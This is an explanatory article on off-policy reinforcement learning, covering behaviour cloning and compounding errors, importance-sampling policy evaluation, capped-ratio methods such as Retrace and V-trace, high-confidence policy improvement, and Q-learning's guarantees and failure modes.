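# Learning a policy from the behaviour of other agents and humans: off-policy methods and what the learner inherits

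## What does it mean to learn one policy from another's behaviour?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns to choose actions from the numerical rewards that follow them. In the simplest case it learns by its own trial and error. An off-policy method improves one policy, or way of acting, using data produced by another. The data may come from a person with a joystick, an older control program or another AI model. Such data is useful where trial and error would be slow, expensive or dangerous. However, the learner may inherit the mistakes and limited experience of whoever produced the data. What it inherits depends largely on whether it copies the recorded actions or uses the data to estimate what those actions led to.

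### The vocabulary

The standard terms come from the Markov decision process, a mathematical model of step-by-step decisions. *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's main textbook, illustrates it with a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. At each step the robot is in a *state*, which in this example is its battery charge, high or low. It takes an *action*, which can be searching for cans, waiting for someone to bring one or, when the battery is low, going back to recharge. The environment then returns a *reward* and a new state. The reward is +1 for each can, and −3 if the battery runs out during a search and someone has to rescue the robot.

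"Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action, so the state must include everything about the past that still matters for the future.

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, written π(a|s). A robot that follows a policy leaves behind a *trajectory*, a sequence of states, actions and rewards. The *return* is the sum of the rewards along it, with later rewards usually counting for less:

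G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The *discount* γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a can that arrives at the tenth step adds about 0.39 to the return instead of 1. Discounting also keeps the sum finite in a task that never ends. A reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9.

The *action value*, written q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following a given policy from then on. Estimating action values is a way to evaluate a policy, and accurate values can also be used to improve it, because a new policy that picks the highest-valued action in every state is at least as good as the old one.

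### Whose data, and whether more can come

In off-policy learning, one policy generates the data and another is evaluated or improved. Sutton and Barto call these the *behaviour policy*, b, and the *target policy*, π. In on-policy learning the two are the same. The uses Sutton and Barto list for off-policy methods include learning from a conventional controller that does not learn, or from "a human expert". But off-policy estimates often vary more and converge more slowly than on-policy ones.

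It also requires *coverage*, which means that every action the target policy might take in a state must have some chance of occurring there under the behaviour policy (π(a|s) > 0 implies b(a|s) > 0). If the can-collecting robot's log comes from an operator who never recharged on a low battery, nothing in the log shows what recharging is worth in that state. An operator who recharged one time in fifty would satisfy the condition, although the estimate would rest on few cases. Coverage is therefore harder to get from very consistent demonstrators, since a person who always does the same thing in a given state provides evidence about only that action. Where coverage holds, the learner can evaluate a new policy from the logged returns by weighting them with the importance ratio, which compares how probable the recorded actions are under the two policies.

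Whether learning is on-policy or off-policy depends on whose behaviour the data record, and whether it is *online* or *offline* depends on whether the learner can gather more data during training. People often confuse these two distinctions, but all four combinations exist.

| | Online: new data keep arriving | Offline: the dataset is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| **On-policy** | A robot acts on its current policy, learns from the result and acts again | An analyst estimates from a finished log how well the policy behind that log performs |
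| **Off-policy** | A robot learns while a person drives it, run after run | A program searches a finished log of someone else's decisions for a better policy |

The lower right-hand cell is offline reinforcement learning. An offline learner that improves on the policy that produced its data is necessarily off-policy, because its own policy now differs from that one. An off-policy learner need not be offline, and this matters in practice because a learner that can still act will eventually find out that an estimate was wrong.

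### Copying a choice, or learning from its consequences

A program can learn from a recorded demonstration in two different ways. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, distinguishes them by their learning signal. Reinforcement learning uses rewards, while imitation learning uses the difference between the learner's behaviour and the expert's.

*Behaviour cloning*, the simplest form of imitation, is supervised learning with the state as the input and the demonstrator's action as the correct answer. It ignores rewards, even if the log contains them. Off-policy reinforcement learning uses the same log as evidence of what followed each action. It evaluates actions by a separately specified reward, not by whether the demonstrator chose them.

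Cloning an operator and comparing returns can produce very different policies from the same log. Suppose an operator faced a low battery 100 times, searched for cans 80 times and recharged 20 times. The return averaged 4 after a search, because some searches ended in a rescue, and 9 after a recharge. A clone will search with a probability of about 0.8, or always if it must pick one action. A learner that compares returns will recharge. If the robot's owner then removes the penalty for rescues, the second learner can recompute the returns from the same log and may change its choice, while the clone's policy will stay the same.

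A reward specifies what the learner should achieve but not how, as Sutton and Barto stress. A demonstration shows one way to achieve a goal without stating the goal. Cloning therefore requires a demonstrator worth copying, while reinforcement learning requires a reward for every recorded step and enough variety in the actions to compare them. Where no reward exists, some methods try to infer one from the behaviour.

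### How copying errors compound

Cloning has a further weakness, regardless of the demonstrator's quality. In ordinary supervised learning, a wrong answer on one example doesn't affect the next example, whereas a policy's actions determine which states it encounters next. Dean Pomerleau's ALVINN, a 1988 neural network that learned to steer a van from human driving, had this problem. Competent drivers stay near the middle of the road, so the data contained few examples of how to return to it.

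*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) considers a task of T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and a clone that disagrees with the expert at a rate ε in the states the expert visits. It shows that the clone's total cost can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε. At each of the T steps, the clone has a chance of roughly ε of making its first mistake. That mistake may take it to a state unlike any in the training data, where it hasn't learned what to do. At worst, it then incurs the full cost of 1 at every remaining step, of which there are at most T. Multiplying the number of steps, the chance of a first mistake and the maximum cost that follows gives T × ε × T, or T²ε.

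The bound is tight up to a constant factor in at least some problems. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a program learns to predict each item of a sequence from the correct previous item, but at test time must use its own previous prediction. For a sequence of 100 items and an error rate of one in a thousand, his formula gives about 4.7 expected mistakes, compared with 0.1 if the inputs were always correct.

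Ross and colleagues propose a repair called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". A first policy learns from the expert's demonstrations. That policy then acts, and the expert labels each state it reached with the action the expert would have taken there. These examples are added to the old ones, a new policy is trained on all of them, and the cycle repeats. The training data therefore come to include states that the learner reaches through its own mistakes. The learner's performance now falls short of the expert's by at most uTε, where ε is the error rate in the learner's own states and u is the most that a single wrong action can reduce performance if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is a small constant and the shortfall grows only in proportion to T. If the mistake can't be repaired, u can be as large as T, and the bound is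 again quadratic in T. In tests on a kart-racing game and on Super Mario Bros., DAgger did better than the earlier methods. The learner is still copying, because DAgger treats the expert's choice as the right answer, and the expert has to be available throughout training.

Later work has qualified both the problem of compounding errors and the remedy of querying the expert. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, in the worst case, such queries bring no improvement over plain cloning. This is compatible with DAgger's guarantee, which depends on an expert who can recover, because the worst case may include mistakes from which nobody can recover. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) reports that cloning often works well in practice and that naive cloning could solve the benchmarks then common in imitation research, so good scores on them were poor evidence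 that a method had overcome compounding errors. How much drift matters in a given task depends largely on whether small mistakes can be undone and whether the demonstrations show someone undoing them.

### Early work on learning by watching

The researchers who first combined demonstrations with reinforcement learning worried instead that a reward may be too rare to find by chance. Whitehead (1991) analysed Q-learning, an off-policy method that estimates the action values of the best policy, whichever policy produced the data. A Q-learning program that starts with no knowledge acts at random until it first reaches the goal. If a random action leads away from the goal more often than towards it, the expected search time grows exponentially with the program's greatest possible distance from the goal.

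Whitehead's remedy, "Learning By Watching", lets a program observe other agents and learn from their states, actions and rewards as if the experience were its own. If the program can watch a skilled agent, and has a rule for starting over after a failed attempt, its search time depends on the length of the solution rather than the size of the space. Watching also helps when all the agents are beginners. If they all watch one another, search time falls roughly in inverse proportion to their number. The analysis assumes that the watcher correctly perceives everyone's states, actions and rewards, which Whitehead considered overly simple.

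Lin (1992), in *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching*, implemented the idea with a learner that stores each experience as a state, an action, the next state and the reward, and presents it to the learning algorithm repeatedly. Lin named this *experience replay*. A *taught lesson* is a sequence of such experiences in which a teacher chose the actions, and the learner replays it in the same way as its own experiences.

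Lin distinguished learning the value of demonstrated actions from supervised copying, which needs a teacher who can demonstrate nearly every situation the learner will meet, is available when a new one comes up, and is an expert. Lin thought people tended to neglect the last requirement. Humans and robots have different sensors, so the best action for someone who sees the whole room may be a poor one for a robot that cannot. A learner that works out the value of each demonstrated action can use bad examples as well as good ones.

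Lin's experiments support the value of lessons better than they support this last claim. In a simulated world of food and moving enemies, he played two games himself as lessons. They made no noticeable difference in an easier version of the task. In a harder version, they sped up learning but did not significantly change the final performance. Lessons helped much more with a real robot that had to dock with its battery charger. Without them, the robot soon learned to avoid obstacles and never learned to dock, because docking required it to bump into the charger. After one lesson it could learn the task, and after four it learned quickly. The lessons in the simulated world were close to optimal, so they hardly tested the effect of a poor teacher. Lin also warned that a neural network trained repeatedly on bad actions may undervalue other actions, because each adjustment also affects its other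 estimates, a problem that a table with a separate entry for every state and action does not have.

In Price and Boutilier's *Implicit Imitation in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, the learner finds out from a mentor with similar abilities what its own actions would do in states it has not yet visited.

Smart and Kaelbling (2002), in *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Robots*, tested imperfect teaching on a real robot. The robot had to steer along a corridor, with a reward of 10 at the far end and zero elsewhere. In the first phase, a simple controller or a person with a joystick drove, while a Q-learning program recorded states, actions and rewards and updated its values without controlling the robot. In the second phase, the program drove and kept learning.

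After watching 30 runs by the simple controller, the learned policy was already significantly faster than the shortest of those runs. After 35 runs of its own, it matched the best one of the researchers could do with the joystick. In a second corridor experiment, a person drove "quite sloppily" during the first phase, often far from the shortest path, but the robot still ended up matching the best human driving. Smart and Kaelbling attributed the faster early progress in that experiment to the variety of the human's driving, which gave the program more to compare than the controller's regular runs did.

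A harder task, driving around an obstacle to a target about three metres away, showed how much the examples helped. The robot needed fifteen examples before it could reach the target, and the whole training took about two hours. In a simulation with no examples and no obstacle, a robot steered at random from the same distance. It reached the target within a week of simulated time in fewer than one in five runs, and the successful runs took six and a half hours on average, longer than the real robot's battery lasted.

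In all these experiments, performance dipped just after the learned policy took control of the robot. Smart and Kaelbling think this happened because the demonstrator's runs had been fairly predictable, and the robot now met more situations that those runs had not contained.

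## How can someone else's trajectories be reweighted to judge a new policy?

The owner of a robot may want to know how well a new policy would perform before letting it take control. If the only data are a log of an operator's runs, averaging the logged returns estimates the value of the operator's policy, not of the new one. *Off-policy evaluation* estimates the new policy's value from the same log. The classic method gives more weight to trajectories that the new policy would produce more often than the operator did, and less to the others. Statisticians call this *importance sampling*, estimating an average under one probability distribution from samples of another.

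### The importance ratio

Take a trajectory that starts in state S₀ and continues with action A₀, state S₁, action A₁ and so on until it ends. The target policy π determines how probable each action is, and the environment determines the probability p of each next state. The probability of the whole trajectory is the product of these factors:

π(A₀|S₀) × p(S₁|S₀, A₀) × π(A₁|S₁) × p(S₂|S₁, A₁) × …

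Under the behaviour policy b, the product is the same except that b replaces π. The p factors don't change, because a search drains the battery at the same rate whoever chose to search. Dividing the first product by the second therefore cancels them and leaves the importance ratio:

ρ = π(A₀|S₀)/b(A₀|S₀) × π(A₁|S₁)/b(A₁|S₁) × …

The ratio depends only on the two policies and the recorded states and actions, so an analyst can compute it without knowing the environment's transition probabilities, which are usually unknown.

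If a trajectory has probability P_b under the behaviour policy and P_π under the target policy, multiplying its return G by the ratio ρ = P_π/P_b makes it contribute as much to the average as it would under the target policy. The expected value of ρG therefore equals the target policy's value, as long as coverage holds.

In the earlier log of 100 low-battery decisions, 80 searches returned 4 on average and 20 recharges returned 9. For simplicity, each trajectory here ends after this one choice. The unweighted average return is 5. To evaluate a policy that picks each action half the time, the analyst gives each search a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each recharge a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The corrected average is (80 × 0.625 × 4 + 20 × 2.5 × 9)/100 = 6.5, halfway between 4 and 9, as it should be.

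### Two ways to average

*Ordinary importance sampling* adds up the weighted returns and divides by the number of trajectories. *Weighted importance sampling* divides by the sum of the ratios instead:

ordinary: (ρ₁G₁ + … + ρₙGₙ) / n

weighted: (ρ₁G₁ + … + ρₙGₙ) / (ρ₁ + … + ρₙ)

Suppose the log contains a single trajectory with a ratio of 10. The ordinary estimate is ten times the observed return, even though the trajectory is very typical of the target policy. The weighted estimate is the observed return itself, which is more sensible but biased, because its expected value is the value of the behaviour policy. With little data, the weighted estimate is therefore biased towards the demonstrator's performance, but this bias disappears as the data grow.

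The ordinary estimate is unbiased, but its variance can be unbounded. The weighted estimate gives no single return a weight above 1, and if returns are bounded, its variance shrinks to zero even when the variance of the ratios is infinite. Sutton and Barto report that the weighted estimate usually has dramatically lower variance in practice, and they strongly prefer it.

They compared the two on a single position in blackjack. The dealer shows a two and the player holds an ace and a two, which count as 13. The target policy takes another card unless the total is 20 or 21, while the player who generates the data takes a card or stops with equal probability. A win gives a return of +1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Each decision that agrees with the target policy multiplies the ratio by 1/0.5 = 2, and any disagreement makes it zero. If the random player takes three cards, as the target policy would,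 and goes bust, the game has a ratio of 8 and enters the ordinary average as −8, even though the largest possible loss is 1.

Sutton and Barto obtained the true value, −0.27726, by simulating 100 million games with the target policy. Both estimators came close to this value after 1,000 games of random play. Over 100 repetitions, the weighted estimator had a much lower error in the early games.

In another of their examples, the ordinary estimator never stabilises. There is one state with two actions, left and right. Going right ends the episode with a reward of 0. Going left returns to the same state with probability 0.9, and otherwise ends the episode with a reward of 1. The target policy always goes left, so it eventually collects the reward and its value is 1. The behaviour policy goes left or right with equal probability.

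Only episodes without a right move count, since the others have a ratio of zero. An episode that returns to the state k times before it ends has a probability of (0.5 × 0.9)ᵏ × 0.5 × 0.1 under the behaviour policy, and its ratio is 2ᵏ⁺¹. Multiplying the two and adding over all k gives 0.1 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 1, so the estimate is correct on average. Its variance depends on the squared ratio, which is 4ᵏ⁺¹. The corresponding sum is

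0.2 × (1 + 1.8 + 1.8² + 1.8³ + …)

which is infinite. Each extra step makes an episode less than half as likely but quadruples its squared weight. An episode of 20 left moves has a ratio of about a million and occurs about once in 78 million episodes. Until such episodes turn up, the average tends to be too low, and when one does, the average jumps. In ten runs, the ordinary estimates had not converged to 1 even after millions of episodes. The weighted estimate is exactly 1 from the first episode that ends with a left move, because every return with a non-zero weight is 1.

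### The cost of length

Long tasks make the problem worse, even if the demonstrator mostly agrees with the new policy. Suppose the target policy always takes one particular action in each state, and the demonstrator takes that action 90% of the time. About 35% of 10-step trajectories will match the target policy throughout. For 100-step trajectories, the proportion falls to 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about one in 37,600. All the others have a ratio of zero. A log of a million 100-step trajectories would contain about 27 with nonzero ratios, and each would have a weight of about 37,600 in the ordinary average. Weighted importance sampling removes this multiplier, but its estimate would still use only those 27 or so returns.

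One improvement uses the fact that an action can't affect rewards that came before it. *Per-decision importance sampling* multiplies each reward only by the ratios of the actions up to that point. With ρ₀ now standing for the ratio of the first action alone, ρ₁ for that of the second, and so on, the corrected return is

ρ₀R₁ + γρ₀ρ₁R₂ + γ²ρ₀ρ₁ρ₂R₃ + …

Leaving out the ratios for actions taken after a reward doesn't change the expected value, because each averages to 1. In any state, the sum over actions of b(a|s) × π(a|s)/b(a|s) is the sum of the target policy's probabilities, which is 1. But including those ratios can greatly increase the variance. In an extreme case from Sutton and Barto, an episode lasts 100 steps and γ is 0, so the return is just the first reward. Ordinary importance sampling would still multiply that reward by 100 ratios, 99 of them irrelevant.

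The per-decision version helps most when rewards arrive throughout the task. In blackjack the only reward comes at the end, so the per-decision version still needs the full product of probability ratios. Sutton and Barto knew of no weighted per-decision estimator that converges to the true value with unlimited data.

### When the demonstrator is a person

All these formulas divide by b(a|s), the probability with which the demonstrator chose the recorded action. A program can store this number each time it acts, but a person with a joystick can't supply it, so the analyst has to estimate it by fitting a model that predicts the person's actions from the states. This is behaviour cloning, but the fitted model is used only to calculate the denominators, not to control the robot.

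Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2018), in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy*, found that estimated behaviour-policy probabilities often give a more accurate result than the true ones, provided that the same data are used to estimate the behaviour policy and evaluate the new one. The estimated probabilities reflect what happened in this particular log, which can differ from the average behaviour that the true probabilities describe.

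Suppose the robot's operator recharges with a true probability of 0.2 but happened to do so 25 times in 100. Each recharge returned 9, and the target policy always recharges. With the true probability, each recharge has a weight of 5 and the ordinary estimate is 25 × 5 × 9/100 = 11.25, which is too high because recharges were over-represented. With the observed frequency of 0.25, the weight is 4 and the estimate is 9. Using the observed frequency corrects only for chance in the choice of actions. If the environment happened to be unusually favourable during the recorded runs, the estimate will still be too high.

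Hanna and colleagues prove that the method converges to the true value if the family of models they fit includes the real behaviour policy. With enough data, its variance is then no higher than with the true probabilities, although it may be higher in small samples.

*Importance Sampling in Reinforcement Learning with an Estimated Behavior Policy* (Hanna, Niekum and Stone, 2021) tests it further. In a small grid world, estimated probabilities reduced the error of all five variants of importance sampling tested, including the weighted and per-decision versions. Estimating the behaviour policy from a separate dataset gave worse results than using the true probabilities, because a separate dataset doesn't contain the same chance variations. On two simulated robots with neural-network policies, the error fell clearly on one, but the difference on the other was not statistically significant.

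Early in training, the neural networks gave the recorded actions low probabilities, which made the weights large and the value estimates too high. As the networks fitted the data more closely, the weights shrank and the estimates became too low. Choosing the network that best predicted held-out actions gave reasonable estimates, but not always the most accurate ones.

The behaviour policies in these experiments were programs, so the experiments are weaker evidence that the method works on human data. A person's choice may depend on what happened several steps earlier, and a model that looks only at the current state will miss this. Hanna and colleagues tried models that take the history into account, but in a five-state test these needed much more data before they gave more accurate estimates than the true probabilities did. The method also assumes that no hidden confounder influenced the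 choices, which is especially doubtful in medicine, where doctors often know things about a patient that are not in the record.

### Capping the ratios

Another approach is to stop the ratios from growing. The main methods combine importance sampling with bootstrapping, in which a learner updates one value estimate from another instead of waiting for the complete return. After each step, the learner compares its estimate for the state and action with the reward that followed plus the discounted value it expects from the next state. The difference is the *temporal-difference error*.

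Retrace, which Munos, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Safe and efficient off-policy reinforcement learning*, computes this error as

δ = R + γ Σ π(a′|S′) Q(S′, a′) − Q(S, A)

where Q is the current estimate of the action value, and the sum averages over the actions the target policy might take next. The method then corrects the value of an earlier action by adding up the errors that followed it, each discounted and multiplied by the ratios of the actions in between. Any ratio above 1 counts as 1, so the product can never explode.

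Munos and colleagues prove that the cap does not permanently distort the result, at least when the learner keeps a separate estimate for every state and action. The error δ already uses the target policy's probabilities for the next action, so its expected value is zero once the estimates are correct, and multiplying it by a smaller weight leaves it at zero. This holds however different the two policies are, and the cap affects only how quickly the estimates converge.

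Capping each ratio at 1, as Retrace does, can slow learning considerably. If one action has a ratio of 0.1 and the next a ratio of 10, the true product is 1, but Retrace multiplies 0.1 by 1 and gives everything that follows a tenth of its proper weight. *Improving the Efficiency of Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning by Accounting for Past Decisions* (2021) points out that no later step can undo this reduction. It proposes weights that depend on the whole history of the trajectory and proves that such methods can still converge.

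V-trace, a related method, does leave a lasting bias. Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018) developed it for *IMPALA*, a system in which many copies of a policy play games in parallel and send their trajectories to a central learner. The learner has usually updated its policy several times by the time a trajectory arrives, so the data are slightly out of date. V-trace estimates the values of states instead of actions, so its error term needs its own importance ratio to correct for the chosen action. Capping that ratio changes the values that V-trace converges to.

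With a cap of 1, V-trace evaluates a policy whose probabilities are proportional to the smaller of b(a|s) and π(a|s). Suppose the operator searches with probability 0.8 and recharges with probability 0.2, while the target policy searches with probability 0.1 and recharges with probability 0.9. The smaller values are 0.1 for searching and 0.2 for recharging, so V-trace evaluates a policy that recharges two-thirds of the time. If searching returns 4 and recharging returns 9, V-trace would converge to about 7.3, but the target policy's true value is 8.5.

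*Off-Policy Actor-Critic with Shared Experience Replay* (2019) shows that more data won't remove this bias, and that the policy V-trace evaluates can be very different from the intended one. In IMPALA, the policy that collects the data is a recent copy of the one being trained, so the two are close. If the data came from a person who acts quite differently, the cap would shift the estimate a long way towards the value of that person's policy. Capped ratios also appear in the training of language models, where the data often come from a slightly older version of the same model.

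### Adding a model of the values

*Doubly robust* estimators reduce variance by predicting most of the return and using importance sampling only to correct the prediction. For a single decision, the estimate is

Σ π(a|S) Q(S, a) + ρ × (G − Q(S, A))

The doubly robust estimate starts with the value that a model predicts for the target policy. It then adds the difference between the observed return and the model's prediction for the recorded action, multiplied by the importance ratio. Suppose the target policy always recharges, the model predicts 8.5 for recharging, and the log contains one recharge with a return of 9 and a ratio of 5. Ordinary importance sampling gives 5 × 9 = 45 from this observation. The doubly robust estimate is 8.5 + 5 × (9 − 8.5) = 11, because the ratio multiplies only the prediction error.

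The estimator is called doubly robust because it is unbiased if either the ratios or the model is correct. When the model is correct, its prediction errors average to zero, so wrong ratios add no bias. This helps with human demonstrators, whose action probabilities are themselves estimates. If both the ratios and the model are wrong, the estimate can be biased. A poor model also leaves large prediction errors, which are multiplied by the ratios, and the product of the ratios over many steps can still be huge.

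Statisticians call the underlying technique a *control variate*, a quantity with a known average that varies with the quantity of interest. Subtracting it and adding back its average cancels some of the noise. Graves and Ghiassian (2022), in *Importance Sampling Placement in Off-Policy Temporal-Difference Methods*, found that many learning algorithms already contain one because they multiply the whole temporal-difference error by the importance ratio, including the old estimate, which needs no correction. When they stopped multiplying the old estimate by the ratio in ten algorithms, all ten learned more slowly on a small test task.

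### When is the evidence good enough to deploy?

A new policy's estimated improvement may be due to luck. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) therefore calculates a lower bound that the policy's true value will exceed with a chosen probability, such as 95%. Large ratios again cause difficulty, because standard bounds depend on the largest value a weighted return could take, even if nothing close to it ever occurs.

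An example is mountain car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car must climb out of a valley. Returns were scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Over 20 steps, a weighted return could in theory exceed a billion, but the largest among 100,000 trajectories was about 316 and the average was 0.191. The Chernoff–Hoeffding inequality, a common bound, guaranteed only that the new policy's expected return was above −5.8 million, which is useless because the return can't be negative.

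Thomas and colleagues cut every weighted return off at a threshold c. This can only lower the average, so a lower bound for the shortened values is also a valid lower bound for the original ones. For n trajectories and a permitted error probability δ (a different quantity from the temporal-difference error), the bound is

mean − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)) − √(2V ln(2/δ) / n)

where the mean and the variance V are those of the shortened returns. A low threshold throws away much of the return, while a high one makes the second term large. The method uses a twentieth of the data to choose c and the rest to compute the bound. For mountain car, the best threshold was around 100, and the bound rose to 0.154, not far below the average of 0.191.

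The amount of data needed can still be very large. In a simulation based on a large company's website, a policy chose between two types of advertisement up to 20 times per visitor. The old policy produced about 0.0765 clicks per trajectory and the new one about 0.086, or about 12% more. Showing with 95% confidence that the new policy was better took 2 million trajectories from the old one. The website could collect that many within a couple of weeks because it had several hundred thousand visitors a day, but a hospital or a robotics laboratory could not.

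*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) turns the bound into a rule for deciding whether to deploy a new policy. The user sets a minimum performance, usually that of the current policy, and an acceptable probability of error. The algorithm uses one fifth of the data to find a promising policy and tests it once on the rest. If the lower bound on the new policy's performance is below the minimum, the algorithm returns "no solution found" and the old policy stays in place. The split matters because testing many candidates on the same data would give each a chance to pass by luck.

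On mountain car, the algorithm needed 900 trajectories to approve a better policy using the strict bound. It needed only 400 when it limited how far the new policy could move from the old one and set that limit by cross-validation. For example, if the old policy takes an action 40% of the time and the new one may move at most halfway towards always or never taking it, the new probability must stay between 20% and 70%. Staying close to the old policy keeps the ratios small but rules out some better policies.

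An approximate bound, based on repeatedly resampling the data, needed as few as 50 trajectories, but it doesn't strictly guarantee the chosen error rate. In the mountain-car tests, however, fewer than 0.6% of approvals were wrong under any of the bounds, compared with the 5% allowed.

Progress is faster when each approved policy can be deployed to collect new data. With 200 trajectories in total and the approximate bounds, this approach reached a scaled return of 0.7 to 0.86 on mountain car, compared with about 0.6 when the original policy generated all the data. The bounds are tighter because the newer data come from policies closer to the next candidate.

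But the risk accumulates over repeated rounds. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* put the probability of ever approving a bad policy at no more than 2δ, however many rounds there were, where δ is the error rate allowed per round. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this to kδ for k rounds. At a 5% error rate per round, the risk could be as high as 50% after ten rounds, and the bound reaches 100% after twenty.

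The guarantees also assume that the environment stays the same and that the behaviour policy's probabilities are known. If a visitor's taste in advertisements changes, a bound computed from last month's data may no longer hold. A human demonstrator's probabilities have to be estimated, and the bound doesn't account for errors in those estimates. Gaps in coverage leave the lower bound valid, because the scaled returns can't be negative and omitting some of them makes the estimate too low on average. However, a good policy may fail the test because the data don't include the behaviour that makes it good.

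## How can a learner do better than every trajectory it was shown?

Importance sampling can give some recorded trajectories more weight than others, but it can't use a trajectory that nobody recorded. A learner that estimates the value of each step separately can join the start of one recording to the end of another, and so find a route that no demonstrator took.

Suppose a log contains two recordings. One goes from X to M and then to a dead end, with a reward of 0. The other goes from Y to M and then to the goal, with a reward of 10. No recording goes from X to the goal, but the log contains enough information to plan that route, because the first recording shows how to get from X to M and the second shows which exit from M leads to the goal.

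### The Q-learning update

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, keeps an estimate Q(S, A) for every state and action. Each recorded step consists of a state S, an action A, a reward R and a next state S′. For each one, the program makes the update

Q(S, A) ← Q(S, A) + α [R + γ maxₐ Q(S′, a) − Q(S, A)]

The update's target is the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, according to the current estimates. The step size α sets how far the old estimate moves towards that target.

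In the example, all estimates start at 0, with α = 1 and γ = 0.9. The first pass through the log gives the move from M to the goal a value of 10. On the second pass, the best action at M is worth 10, so the move from X to M gets a value of 0.9 × 10 = 9. A policy that picks the highest-valued action now goes from X to M to the goal.

The demonstrations include each exit from M once. If a policy cloned from them takes each exit half the time, it averages 4.5 from X. Reweighting whole trajectories doesn't help, because the only recording from X takes the wrong exit and so has an importance ratio of zero. More data would eventually include the full route, but recordings that match a whole route become rarer as routes get longer, as in importance sampling. Where actions always have the same effect, Q-learning only needs each correct exit to appear once, in any recording.

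Q-learning's update needs no importance ratio, even though the demonstrator chose the actions. Q(S, A) is the value of taking A in S, so it doesn't matter how likely the demonstrator was to take A. The environment determines the reward and the next state. The demonstrator's policy could affect the target only through the next action, and Q-learning replaces that action with the one that has the highest value in its table. The learner therefore doesn't have to estimate a human demonstrator's action probabilities. Versions that add up several recorded rewards before using an estimate generally still need ratios, as Sutton and Barto note.

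### Sarsa and the value of the behaviour itself

A closely related method, Sarsa, uses the action A′ that actually came next:

Q(S, A) ← Q(S, A) + α [R + γ Q(S′, A′) − Q(S, A)]

Sarsa is named after the five items in its update: S, A, R, S′, A′. In the recording from X, the next action led to the dead end, so Sarsa leaves the value of moving from X to M at 0. With many recordings in which the demonstrator picked exits from M at random, that value would settle near 4.5. This is correct for the demonstrator's behaviour, but not for the best behaviour the log makes possible.

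Programs normally use Sarsa on-policy, to learn from their own actions. Sutton and Barto compare it with Q-learning on a grid where the shortest path to the goal runs along the edge of a cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1, and a fall gives −100 and returns the program to the start. Both programs take a random action 10% of the time. Q-learning learns the values of the path along the edge, which would be optimal without random actions, and occasionally falls when a random action takes it over the edge. Sarsa's values take the random actions into account, so it learns a longer, safer path and collects more reward during training. If the random actions gradually stop, both methods end up with the shortest path.

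Q-learning therefore calculates its values as if every later choice will be perfect. This is useful when the demonstrator was clumsy, but misleading if the robot that will use the values is clumsy too. The difference between the two updates also affects what a program learns when a person interrupts it.

### What the convergence guarantee requires

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the estimates converge to the optimal action values with probability 1 if the program keeps a separate table entry for every state and action. The proof also requires bounded rewards and a log that includes every action in every state infinitely often. For each entry, the step sizes must add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number, so that the estimates can move as far as necessary while the noise from individual steps averages out. A step size of 1/n on the nth visit satisfies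 both conditions.

Watkins and Dayan's proof treats the log as a deck of cards, with one recorded step on each card and the newest on top. To take an action, a player searches down the deck for a card with the current state and chosen action. The player uses each matching card with probability equal to the step size, and otherwise keeps searching. After using a card, the player collects its reward, moves to its next state and continues with only the older cards. Watkins and Dayan show that Q-learning's estimates are exactly the optimal values for this game. As the deck grows, the game's rewards and transitions become more like those of the real environment, and so do its optimal values.

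The recorded steps needn't be consecutive, so a learner can mix single steps from many people. But Watkins and Dayan point out that replaying a fixed log indefinitely gives the best policy for the observed sample, not for the actual environment. If a robot that searches on a low battery drains it completely 30% of the time, three recorded searches have about a one-in-three chance of all ending safely. If they do, replaying them a million times would still teach the robot that searching is safe.

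A human demonstrator can't reasonably be expected to try every action in every situation. A good driver would have to steer towards the wall repeatedly from every position. Watkins and Dayan argue that no method could guarantee finding the best policy in a random environment without such complete experience. A skilled person's log will therefore usually be too limited for the guarantee to apply, even if it contains an excellent route. If the learner stores values in a table, an action nobody tried keeps its arbitrary starting value. If that value is high, the learner will prefer the action without evidence that it is good. A neural network estimates the values of untried actions from the data it has, which can lead to extrapolation error.

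Even actions that do appear in the data can look too good, because the maximum of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. In an example from Sutton and Barto, a program can stop immediately with a reward of 0 or move to a state B. Every action in B ends the task with a random reward that has a mean of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 1, so moving to B is worse on average than stopping. But if B has ten actions and the program has tried each once, the highest of the ten rewards will be about 1.4 on average. Q-learning therefore chooses B much more often than stopping at first. *Double Q-learning* largely removes this bias by keeping two tables, learned from different steps. One table selects the best next action and the other supplies its value, so a lucky reward that makes one table select an action does not also inflate the value used for that action.

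### How the guarantee is lost

Tables are impractical for most real tasks. Eight identical boxes on a five-by-five grid can be arranged in more than a million ways, and a car's camera may never record the same image twice. Practical systems therefore use *function approximation*, in which a formula or neural network with a limited number of adjustable weights estimates all the values. Correcting one value then changes others too, as Lin warned.

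Sutton and Barto show how this can go wrong with a single weight w. The estimated value of one state is w, and that of the next is 2w. The first state's only action leads to the second, with a reward of 0. If w is 10, the first state seems undervalued because it leads to a state worth 20. The update raises w, which also raises the second state's value by twice as much. Each update multiplies w by 1 + α(2γ − 1). With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, that is 1.08, so w grows from 10 to about 22,000 after 100 updates.

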